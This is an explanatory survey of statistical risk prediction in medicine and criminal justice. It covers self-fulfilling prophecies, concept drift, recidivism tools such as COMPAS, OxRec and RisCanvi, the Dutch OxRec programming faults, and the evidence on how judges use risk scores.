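*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses how a medical model can keep or improve its AUC while harming patients. In its main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and decides to treat only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours get a poor forecast, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the people it helps.

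A hypothetical example shows why the AUC does not detect this. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Under the old policy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive. These 20 additional deaths widen the gap in survival between the groups, which raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71.

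A calibration check would reveal the change, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore be a sign of success as well as of harm. So can a falling AUC, which may mean that doctors have helped the patients at highest risk. If the hospital in the example retrained its model to predict 20%, it would restore the calibration but continue to withhold the treatment.

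The proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the new policy depends on a single yes-or-no feature. The simulations, which used no patient data, suggest that such harm can occur without extreme treatment effects.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, describe a similar possibility in sentencing. They imagine Terrell, an 18-year-old with no criminal record. A judge sends him to prison because of a high risk score. He joins a gang there for protection, and after his release he kills someone for the gang. A validation study would count his high score as a correct prediction.

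Over time, this process can turn an irrelevant fact into a good predictor. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen use the example of blue hair. Suppose that courts imprison 60% of defendants with blue hair and 20% of the rest, and that 50% of people reoffend after prison and 30% after probation, whatever their hair colour. Overall reoffending rates are then 42% for people with blue hair and 34% for everyone else. The gap disappears if researchers compare only people who received the same sentence, but in real data that comparison can mislead if judges also responded to unrecorded facts that affect reoffending. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen accept that this method is crude, and they want tools to give a separate prediction for each possible sentence.

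They do not propose a moratorium on risk scores. A judge without a score can also send someone to prison on a hunch that the person will reoffend, and prison can then cause the reoffending. The hunch would be harder to examine than the score. A low score could also spare a defendant from a harmful sentence.

### How much direct evidence there is

Little direct evidence shows that a deployed risk score has caused the outcomes it predicted. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call their argument a proof of concept and do not try to identify real cases. They support its two steps separately. Some courts have cited scores when refusing probation, and studies that compare otherwise similar defendants have found more reoffending after prison, and even after short periods of pre-trial detention. This evidence makes the full sequence from score to prison to reoffending plausible, but it does not measure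 how often that sequence occurs. Perdomo and colleagues tested their methods on a real data set but simulated the response to the predictions.

Coma care is a more direct case. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they forecast a poor outcome. The forecast leads to the death, but nobody can tell from the death whether the patient would have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Both kinds prevent doctors from learning whether the forecast was right.

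A score can make its own predictions come true or prove false only if it changes someone's decisions. So for most tools, a self-fulfilling effect is a possibility to test for, and a good AUC is not evidence against it.

### When the world or the rules change

A model can also become outdated even when nobody responds to it. Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution that a model has to predict, whatever the cause. Suppose 20% of defendants missed their hearings, and the rate fell to 12% after the court started sending text messages. A model trained on the old records will still predict 20%. Raji and colleagues describe such outdated overestimates as "zombie predictions". If the messages help everyone about equally, the old model still ranks people correctly, and refitting it to a few months of new data will correct the predicted rate.

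Retraining is slower when the outcome takes years to observe. The Georgia parole table records three-year outcomes for people released between 2013 and 2015, so those outcomes were not complete until 2018. A model trained on that table and used in 2019 would rely on data about people who had left prison four to six years earlier. Retraining more often would not remove the three-year wait.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that equations estimated from past data can break down when the rules change, because they partly summarise how people behave under the existing rules. Economists had used such equations, including one linking inflation to unemployment, to compare policies. But if a government accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms will come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the old relation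 may disappear. Lucas accepted that the equations could forecast well in the short term, but denied that this made them a guide to new policies. The proposed remedy was to build models from things that a policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

The jail's table can illustrate the critique. Suppose the court announces stricter supervision for anyone who has moved house, and 250 of the 500 movers stop reporting their moves. Suppose these are the riskier half, and police rearrest 125 of them. The recorded movers now have a rearrest rate of 34% (85 of 250), and the recorded non-movers have a rate of 29% (215 of 750). The gap has shrunk from 24 percentage points to about five, although nobody's risk has changed. Retraining would recalibrate the model but could not restore the information people had stopped giving. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*,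 Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) likewise consider customers who change their records to suit a lender's model a harder problem than the effect of the interest rate, which a lender could include in its predictions.

A mere correlation survives any change of rules that leaves its causes alone. If unstable income causes both moving and arrest, a new rule on parking fines will probably not stop movers from having a higher arrest rate. So the conclusion people sometimes draw from Lucas, that only relations grounded in a mechanism survive a change of rules, is too strong. A known mechanism also doesn't guarantee that a relation will survive. If moving leads to arrest because court letters go to the wrong address, the relation ends when the court switches to text messages. Knowing the mechanism is useful because it lets us identify which change would break the relation.

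Models built to meet Lucas's objection can also be wrong about what stays fixed when the rules change. They stay reliable only if their theory of behaviour is roughly right. In *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models* (2003), Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested models of the American economy across changes in monetary policy. Some models in which people look ahead and respond to policy were less stable than simpler ones fitted to past patterns.

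Frequent retraining is often enough when outcomes arrive quickly, errors in the meantime do little harm, and people have little reason to disguise their features. A service that predicts journey times, for example, can correct its predictions within minutes. For slower decisions, Raji and colleagues, like van Geloven's team, favour making a separate prediction under each option, because this should remain more reliable when policies change. But past records contain no outcomes for an option that nobody has tried. A court that wants to know in advance what stricter supervision of movers would do needs a trial or a well-supported account of how people will respond, since it could learn the effect from retraining only after the rule had affected them.

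## Recidivism scores and what their validation shows

Parole boards had statistical forecasts of reoffending long before they had computers. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. For each of 21 facts in the files, he worked out which groups of men had violated parole less often than average, and gave each man one point for every such group he belonged to. Only 1.5% of the men with 16 points or more had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with fewer than five. Burgess tested the score on the same men he had used to build it, so these rates probably overstate how well it would have worked on new prisoners. One of the 21 facts, "social type", was itself somebody's judgement of the man, such as "hobo" or "ne'er-do-well". Illinois began to use the method in the 1930s.

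In the 1970s the American federal parole board adopted a short checklist based mainly on criminal record. Canadian psychologists then built longer questionnaires that also covered work, friends and drug use, so that staff could use the answers to plan treatment as well as predict reoffending. COMPAS, which dates from 1998, follows this approach. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which an American foundation released in 2013, is again a short checklist.

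### What goes in and what comes out

| Tool | Where | Facts about the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | American courts, prisons and probation | Mainly age, criminal history, work and schooling, drug problems | 1 to 10, by rank in a comparison group |
| PSA | American courts, before trial | Nine facts about age, the current charge and past record | Two scores from 1 to 6, for missing court and for a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence |
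| OxRec | Dutch probation, 2018 to February 2026 | Thirteen, including age, sex, past violence, income, neighbourhood and drug misuse | Percentage chance of any new offence and of a violent one, within one and two years |
| RisCanvi | Prisons in Catalonia, since 2009 | 43, of which 20 are fixed and 23 can change | Low, medium or high risk |

A clerk can work out the PSA by hand. For the new-arrest score, a pending charge adds three points, being 22 or younger adds two, and an earlier jail or prison sentence adds two. Four other facts about the person's record bring the maximum to 13, and a table converts the total to the 1-to-6 scale.

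OxRec also adds up weights, but a statistical program calculated them. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, researchers at Oxford fitted the model in 2016 to records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. In the violence score, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. Each weight is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so drug misuse multiplies the predicted rate of violent reoffending by e^0.4117, or about 1.5, if all other factors are the same. Being a woman multiplies it by e^−1.364, or about a quarter.

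Most of these tools also sort people into categories, and the cut-offs vary. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, defines "high" as a 50% chance or more for any new offence and 30% or more for a violent one. On STATIC-99R, a checklist that Dutch probation workers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, "high" starts at 19.6%. The workers see only the category and the points for STATIC-99R, so they could easily assume that "high" means the same on both tools.

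### What a validation study does

Researchers validate a recidivism score by following the records of people who received it, or whose scores they calculated from old files, for a fixed period. They check how well the score ranked people by risk and whether its predicted percentages matched the rates in the records. The records cover arrests or convictions rather than offences. These studies also don't show whether judges decide better with a score. Trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) have examined that question.

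Before Dutch probation adopted OxRec, its developers tested it on a 2011–2012 cohort of 15,401 people in the Netherlands. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden, and the predicted risks were much too high. The developers corrected the average predicted risk by multiplying every prediction by the same factor, but the weights were still based on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. The Dutch study also defined 11 of the 13 features differently. In the Swedish data, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch staff also counted voluntary work and looking after children.

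An AUC of 0.68 is typical for recidivism tools. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of AI in judicial decisions, cites a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, in which AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine sentencing tools, the range was 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. An older review of 68 studies from 13 countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences. Very few validation studies report calibration, which a court needs to judge whether a risk estimate such as "36%" is accurate.

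The AUC does not show how often a "high-risk" label is correct, because that depends on how common the outcome is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that, for a tool with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of these labels are correct if half of all people have the outcome, 25% if a tenth do, and 10% if only 3% do. Violent offences are much rarer than arrests of any kind, so a "high-risk" label for violence is likely to be wrong for most of the people given it. The paper accepts that such a tool may still be useful for planning, or for offering help that does not restrict anyone's liberty.

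It is also unclear how much these scores measure beyond age. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that their AUC was only slightly lower for age and for race than for rearrest. This means the scores separated younger from older defendants nearly as well as they separated defendants who were rearrested from those who were not. Because age predicts arrest, this result doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, but it weakens the claim that a high score identifies something about the individual.

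### Untrained people and a model with two features

The Broward County records became the standard test data after the news organisation ProPublica published them with an investigation in 2016. ProPublica had obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked whether they were charged again within two years. Among those with no new charge, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

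Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the same records for *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They recruited people through a website that pays for small tasks and showed each of them short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving sex, age, the current charge and a summary of past offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years and then learned whether they were right. A typical participant was right a little over 62% of the time. A majority vote among 20 participants was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same 1,000 defendants. Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression using only age and the number of earlier convictions, and its accuracy was 66.8%.

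The company behind COMPAS, by then called equivant, replied that the study had confirmed the tool's quality, since its AUC was about 0.70. It added that the risk score uses six inputs, and that most of the 137 questions critics mention are used to assess what help people need. Alexander Holsinger and colleagues (2018) pointed out that individual participants had done worse than COMPAS and only groups of 20 had matched it, whereas a defendant usually faces one judge.

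Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020). Under the original conditions, they got almost the same result. But algorithms did better than people on three other data sets, and the gap was widest when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such feedback. Algorithms also did better when the descriptions included more risk factors, which suggests that people find it hard to weigh a lot of information.

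For violent crime, COMPAS was right about 89% of the time and participants without feedback about 60%. But COMPAS was only about as accurate as a forecast of no violence for anyone, because only about 11% of the defendants had a new violent arrest. The participants mainly erred by predicting violence far too often. That is a real weakness in a human judge, but a printed reminder of the base rate might correct much of it.

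These replies are a good answer to the claim that untrained people predict as well as algorithms. They are a much weaker answer to the result about two features, which is another case of a complex model predicting little better than a simple one. A court that only wants a forecast could get about the same accuracy from a table of ages and convictions, which any defendant could check. The longer questionnaire therefore needs a justification other than accuracy, and equivant says it helps staff decide what to treat.

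### Markers, changeable factors and causes

That defence depends on which kind of predictor the questionnaire records. Helena Kraemer and colleagues set out the usual terms in *Coming to Terms With the Terms of Risk* (1997). A risk factor is anything that comes before an outcome and correlates with it. A risk factor that nobody can change, such as age at first arrest, is a fixed marker. Employment is a changeable risk factor, because a person can find or lose a job, but it is a causal risk factor only if changing it changes the chance of the outcome.

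A recidivism score can be equally accurate whether the factors it uses cause reoffending or are only correlated with it. Showing that a factor is a cause requires other evidence, such as a randomised trial or an event that changed the factor for reasons unrelated to people's risk of reoffending.

Most prison and probation services that plan treatment around a score follow the risk-need-responsivity approach, which the Canadian psychologists Don Andrews, James Bonta and colleagues developed. Under this approach, staff should give the most intensive help to people at the highest risk, direct it at "criminogenic needs", and deliver it in a way that suits the person. These needs are predictors of reoffending that can change: antisocial attitudes, personality traits such as impulsiveness, criminal friends, problems with family, work or school, drug and alcohol misuse, and a lack of leisure activities.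 "Criminogenic" means crime-producing, so calling a need criminogenic is a causal claim, and the evidence for that claim varies widely from one need to another.

Researchers have tested attitudes and habits of thought most thoroughly. Nana Landenberger and Mark Lipsey (2005) reviewed 58 studies of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thinking behind their actions. Reoffending was about 30% with the therapy and 40% without it. In randomised trials in Chicago, Sara Heller and colleagues (2017) found that a programme of this kind for teenage boys reduced participants' arrests for violent crime by 45% to 50% while it lasted. Results in prisons are weaker. Gabrielle Beaudry and colleagues (2021) combined 29 randomised trials of psychological treatment in prison and found less reoffending overall, but the effect was no longer clear without the small trials.

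Zheng Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 22,275 released Swedish prisoners, comparing periods when a person was taking medication for addiction with periods when the same person was not. The rate of violent reoffending was about half as high during the periods on medication. Comparing people with themselves rules out confounders that stay fixed, such as childhood, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that people take their medication when their lives are going well.

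Having a job predicts less reoffending, but it is much less certain that work causes the reduction. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026), a Dutch news report, calls having a job a major factor in staying out of trouble. Nearly half of former prisoners are back in contact with the justice system within two years, it reports, compared with about 34% of people who did community service or were under probation supervision, and it asks why one punishment works so much better. Part of the answer, according to the report, is that people who go to prison are more likely to have a record already. Christy Visher and colleagues (2005) combined eight randomised trials of employment programmes for people with criminal records and found no significant reduction in reoffending. The programmes may not have led to lasting jobs, in which case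 the trials provide little evidence about work itself, but they still test the kind of help a probation office can provide.

After Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of New Orleans in 2005, many people leaving prison could not return to their old neighbourhoods. David Kirk (2009) estimated that living in a different parish reduced their chance of going back to prison within a year by about 15 percentage points. A move can evidently predict a worse outcome in the records, as in the jail's invented table, and still help some people.

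The evidence on friends, family and leisure is still mostly correlational. People who spend their evenings with other offenders reoffend more, but they choose their friends, so the company they keep may not be the cause. More studies have examined education in prison, and they tend to find less reoffending among people who took part, but prisoners usually decide whether to enrol.

### The proposal to replace prediction with intervention

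In *Interventions over Predictions* (2018), Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and colleagues argue that the debate over recidivism scores has focused too much on accuracy and bias and too little on what the scores are for. A forecast of crime treats the person's circumstances and the justice system as fixed. But jail can itself lead to crime, and using scores to send people back to jail keeps that cycle going.

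In their alternative, machine learning would first search the records for features that correlate with reoffending. Researchers would then test whether those features cause it, using methods such as randomised experiments or comparisons of closely matched people. A court would get a diagnosis of what is driving a person's offending and evidence about what helps, instead of the number it now gets for how dangerous the person is.

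The proposal corrects a weakness in the risk-need-responsivity approach, which can turn a predictor into a treatment target before anyone has tested it. It is less convincing as a replacement for every use of prediction. A judge who can only release or detain a defendant still needs a forecast. Barabas and colleagues could answer that the judge should have other options, such as offering transport to court, but until those exist the judge has to choose between release and detention.

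Evidence about causes is also harder to gather than evidence for a forecast. Forecasts can draw on nearly a century of parole records, but even for employment programmes, eight trials have not established whether they work. An effect found on average may also be absent in the person before the court, so the word "diagnosis" overstates what these methods can usually show.

Another objection concerns courts' power over the causes of reoffending. A court cannot fix a housing shortage or the way police patrol a district. If the cause is drug use, it can order treatment and punish people who miss appointments, so someone with a minor charge and many problems might spend longer under supervision than a forecast of risk would have justified. A court could learn from evidence about causes that treatment works, but not how much treatment it may impose.

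### Eight years of wrong numbers from OxRec

The Netherlands has had the most closely documented failure of a recidivism tool, and it had nothing to do with any of this. Dutch probation workers advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people, and from 2018 they had to complete OxRec for each report. In 2023 and 2024 they did so about 43,500 times a year. The inspectorate examined the program's code in 2025 and found three faults that had been there since the start:

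- The program had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for everyone else. Prisoners' risks came out too low and other people's too high.
- It treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, they then got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one.
- In the score for any reoffending, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 where the published model has 0.571.

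To avoid discrimination, the probation service also left out migration background, giving everyone 30.75% of its weight because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. The service had no data on severe mental illness such as psychosis, so the program scored everyone as not having one, which made the predicted risk too low for those who did.

The inspectorate estimated the combined effect by running every possible set of answers, more than 2.9 million, through both the existing program and the model its developers had intended.

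| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The predicted chance of any reoffending was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. Someone with a correct risk of 52% might therefore be given 47% and rated "medium" instead of "high". The effect on violence scores was smaller because the two formulas differ less for violence.

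The figures of 21% and 6% are shares of the answer combinations in the simulation, but they have since appeared as shares of real cases that went wrong. Inspectie JenV's own press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds the first figure up to "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The simulation counted each combination once, however rare it is. A combination with severe mental illness counts as much as one without, although most people on probation have no such illness. The share of real cases that went wrong could be higher or lower, and nobody has calculated it. The 21% also reflects the effect of the two missing features, not just programming faults.

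The inspectorate warned the probation service in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, when the report came out. In a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says the aim is to bring the tool back once all the improvements are in place. Until then, workers rely on their own structured judgement and a colleague's check. The ministry regrets the errors but says nobody can now establish whether they changed any advice or sentence, because each probation report rested on a human judgement that no one can reconstruct. Asked why the suspension had taken so long, the state secretary replied in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026) that new working arrangements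 for so many staff had needed careful preparation.

### Why nobody noticed

The formulas were public, so a tester could have exposed the swap by working out one invented prisoner's risk by hand and comparing it with the program's result. The inspectorate found that there were too few software tests to catch such a fault. The Dutch validation study could not have caught it, because it tested the model before the service put its own version into use, and nobody repeated the validation afterwards. No single person or body was responsible for the algorithms, and what expertise the service had was scattered across its three constituent organisations.

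Probation workers were also unlikely to notice in everyday use that the scores were wrong. Nobody can tell from one case that 34% should have been 39%. Workers often don't find out whether a person reoffended, and the program did not show them the weights. They would also expect many wrong forecasts even if the program worked correctly, because its AUC was 0.68. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, which probably made them less likely to trust a suspicion that a score was wrong.

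Even a rough statistical check might have missed the fault. Suppose that 50% of released prisoners and 34% of an equally large group of other people reoffend. A program that swaps the two rates still predicts the correct overall rate of 42%. The error appears only when someone checks the groups separately and finds that the prisoners reoffend more often than predicted and the others less often.

### The minister's answers on income and neighbourhood

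The swapped formulas would have produced wrong percentages even if every feature in OxRec were a proven cause of reoffending. Repairing the program restores the forecast that the developers intended, but it does not show whether a higher income would keep anyone from reoffending.

The two issues became linked in parliament because the inspectorate had also objected to the use of income and a neighbourhood score, which may stand in for ethnic origin. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked whether neighbourhood, income and education are statistically related to reoffending. The state secretary, Van Bruggen, said they are, and agreed that ignoring such factors could make an estimate less realistic. The probation service was still investigating whether any features led to unjustified distinctions between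 people, and would remove only those that did.

These answers are right, but only about prediction. The service could have measured the loss of accuracy, but the inspectorate found that it had never compared OxRec with and without the two features. The service itself estimated that the neighbourhood score changes the predicted chance of reoffending by an average of zero to two percentage points, so removing it would probably reduce accuracy only slightly.

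Removing a feature properly requires refitting the whole model, because the weights depend on one another. Removing income will shift some of its weight to education, since people with little schooling tend to earn less. For the same reason, the weight on education did not measure the effect of more schooling even in the original model.

### Seventy-eight models for the same prisoners

Even a correct program could run any of many equally good models. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied how much the choice of model matters for RisCanvi, which Catalan prison staff use to advise on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation. The tool predicts whether someone will return to prison on a new sentence within five years. They tested it on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. Its predictions were correct for 71.5%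 of them, but predicting that no one would return would have been correct for 71%, and the tool missed 84% of those who did return.

Singh and Castillo then fitted simple points-based models to records of about 10,000 earlier releases. They required that a worse answer never lower a person's score, so that progress in prison could never raise it. This rule is sensible for motivating prisoners, but it doesn't guarantee that progress lowers their risk of reoffending. Their search found 78 models with almost the same training error and similar error rates across groups.

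All 78 gave the same label to nearly 70% of the people in the test. For the other 30%, or about 560 people, at least one model disagreed with the rest. Two models picked at random agreed about 91% of people. Singh and Castillo consider this disagreement limited, and a worst-case calculation supports them. If each model is wrong about a share L of people and the errors are spread as evenly as possible, two models disagree whenever one is right and the other wrong, so for a large set of models

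lowest possible agreement ≈ 1 − 2 × L × (1 − L)

With L at 35%, agreement could have been as low as about 54%. Actual agreement was much higher because the models mostly made mistakes about the same people, and their disagreements were mostly near the cut-off between labels. Earlier studies of COMPAS data found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements had already excluded many of the more unusual models.

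The models' weights differed far more than their predictions did, so a prisoner who asks which problem to work on could get different answers depending on which model is used, even when the models predict similar risks.

When the models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score that any of them produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. On the test data, this policy wrongly flagged 28% of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 43% for their basic points-based models, but it missed 31% of those who returned, up from 17%. They accept the added risk to the public because a wrong "high-risk" label can keep someone in prison. The argument is weaker when staff use the same score to plan rehabilitation, because a prisoner with a low score could then miss out on a programme.

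## What happens when judges are given risk scores

Judges are almost always free to ignore a risk score, so to find out what effect it has, researchers have to compare decisions and their outcomes when judges have the score with those when they don't. Such studies came late, and for several years the strongest case for giving scores to courts was a simulation in which a model replaced the judge.

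### The New York projection

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of 758,027 New York City defendants who faced a pretrial release decision. They trained boosted decision trees to predict who would miss a court date if released. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released then missed court. They projected that a court following the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. The first figure refers to missed court dates, though other writers often quote it as a reduction in crime.

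Part of the design avoids the problem of selective labels by starting with lenient judges. Suppose the earlier example counted missed court dates instead of rearrests, with 120 among the strict judge's 600 releases and 200 among the lenient judge's 800. Detaining the 200 of those 800 whom the model ranks as riskiest would leave 600 free. If 110 of those 200 had missed court, only 90 of the remaining 600 did. That is 25% fewer than the strict judge's 120, with the same number of people released. Nobody has to guess outcomes, because the records cover all 800 people. The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants.

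The citywide figures depend on more assumptions. The model would release some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers estimated their outcomes from those of released people with similar files. They also had to make assumptions about what judges want. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may have misread the risk, or may think that jail would do the teenager too much harm. To address this, the researchers ran more simulations, in which the model could also reduce rearrests and the share of detainees who were Black or Hispanic. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study, notes that the model chose only between release and detention and did not decide whether to set bail or how much. Above all, the projection assumes that the court follows the model every time.

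Later work supports the claim that some judges misread risk. The economist Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 32% of New York judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Roughly, this means that if these judges had assessed the risks accurately, no consistent way of weighing the harms of detention against the dangers of release would justify their decisions. The finding does not show that they would decide better if they saw a score.

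### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

In 2011 a Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Judges already received risk predictions, but the law added a recommendation to release people at low or moderate risk without money bail, and it required judges who disagreed to record a reason.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examines the results using more than a million criminal cases. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

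The number of people who left jail before trial rose much less than the number excused from paying, presumably because many of them would have paid anyway. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also increased somewhat. Some increase is expected when more people are released, but the New York projection had raised hopes of releasing many more people without such an increase. The study compares periods before and after a law that also changed other parts of Kentucky's criminal justice system, so it cannot fully isolate the effect of the score. Because the predictions were not new, the initial jump in releases is better evidence for the effect of a recommendation than for the value of a forecast.

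### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia added two risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. One was meant to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison, and the other to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) used two methods to measure the effects.

People whose risk scores fall just on either side of a cut-off are nearly alike but receive different recommendations, so comparing them shows whether judges respond to the scores. In nonviolent cases, people just inside the low-risk category were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges did respond to the scores, but they followed the recommendation to avoid jail in only 44% of the cases in which they received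 one.

To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in outcomes among people eligible for a score with the change among people who were not. For nonviolent offenders, neither the chance of incarceration nor the average sentence changed. Judges had become more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, although the policy was meant only to make them more lenient with low scorers. The share convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point, when it should have fallen if the scores had helped judges to identify the right people. In 15 other versions of the analysis, few effects were clearly different from zero. In the version most favourable to the score, there were slightly fewer new charges after five to seven years, but sentences in that sample were also somewhat longer.

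The sex-offender score had the opposite of its intended effect. Among people convicted of rape, the incarceration rate fell by five percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover, because they could cite it as a second opinion if someone they released reoffended. Several judges told them so in interviews.

The scores also affected some groups more than others. The nonviolent score adds 13 points for being under 30, but only nine for five or more earlier terms in jail or prison. After its introduction, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase was 15 percentage points in a simulation in which judges always followed the recommendations.

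The gap in sentences between Black and white defendants did not clearly change statewide, although the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. Among the half of judges who responded most to the score, sentences for Black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient despite a high score when the defendant was white. Stevenson and Doleac add that racial gaps in bail also widened after courts adopted scores, largely because regions differed in how much they used them. For example, if courts with mostly white defendants respond most to a lenient recommendation, a statewide gap can grow even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

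As in Kentucky, judges appeared to use the score less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Their simulations suggest that if judges had followed the score strictly, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences.

### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

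A randomised trial can separate the effect of a score from that of a new law or a changing crime rate. Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere have run several trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in which each case is randomly assigned to have the PSA shown to the judge or not. When the PSA is shown, the judge sees the scores and a recommendation that a separate local formula derives from them.

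In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges made their decisions at a short hearing. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from 1,891 cases there. In Utah, judges in four counties worked from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. They saw the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement and whatever criminal history they chose to look up.

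Imai and colleagues analyse 9,855 cases from Utah, where the researchers randomised by defendant. Judges saw the PSA at all of a person's arrests or at none of them. The analysis includes only each person's first arrest during the study, which makes it less likely that seeing the score in an earlier case affected a judge's decision in a later one.

In the table, "release" means the defendant does not have to pay. The figures are shares of all cases in each group. The last row for Utah is the share of cases that remains after the other three rows.

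| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Wisconsin, PSA hidden | Wisconsin, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge releases, PSA recommends release | 54.1% | 57.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Judge releases, PSA does not | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge sets cash bail, PSA recommends release | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge sets cash bail, PSA does not recommend release | 15.8% | 18.2% | 29.0% | 30.3% |

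When judges saw the PSA, the share of cases in which they agreed with it rose by similar amounts in both places, from 69.9% to 75.5% in Wisconsin and from 42.3% to 48.3% in Utah. The effect on cash bail differed because the judges' usual practices differed. Wisconsin judges were more lenient than the tool. After seeing it, they set bail more often for people it rated as risky and less often for the rest, so the overall share given cash bail stayed at about 25%. Utah judges were much harsher than the tool, and the share given cash bail fell from 81.7% to 76.4%.

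Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the Wisconsin judges made fewer mistakes with the PSA. They count a decision as correct if the judge sets cash bail for someone who would otherwise have missed court or been arrested, or releases someone who would not. The error rate was the same with and without the PSA. Following the tool's recommendations alone would have led to more errors than the judges made about missed court dates and violent arrests, mainly because it recommended bail for people who would not have missed court or been arrested. A large language model tested in the same paper in 2024 also did worse than the judges.

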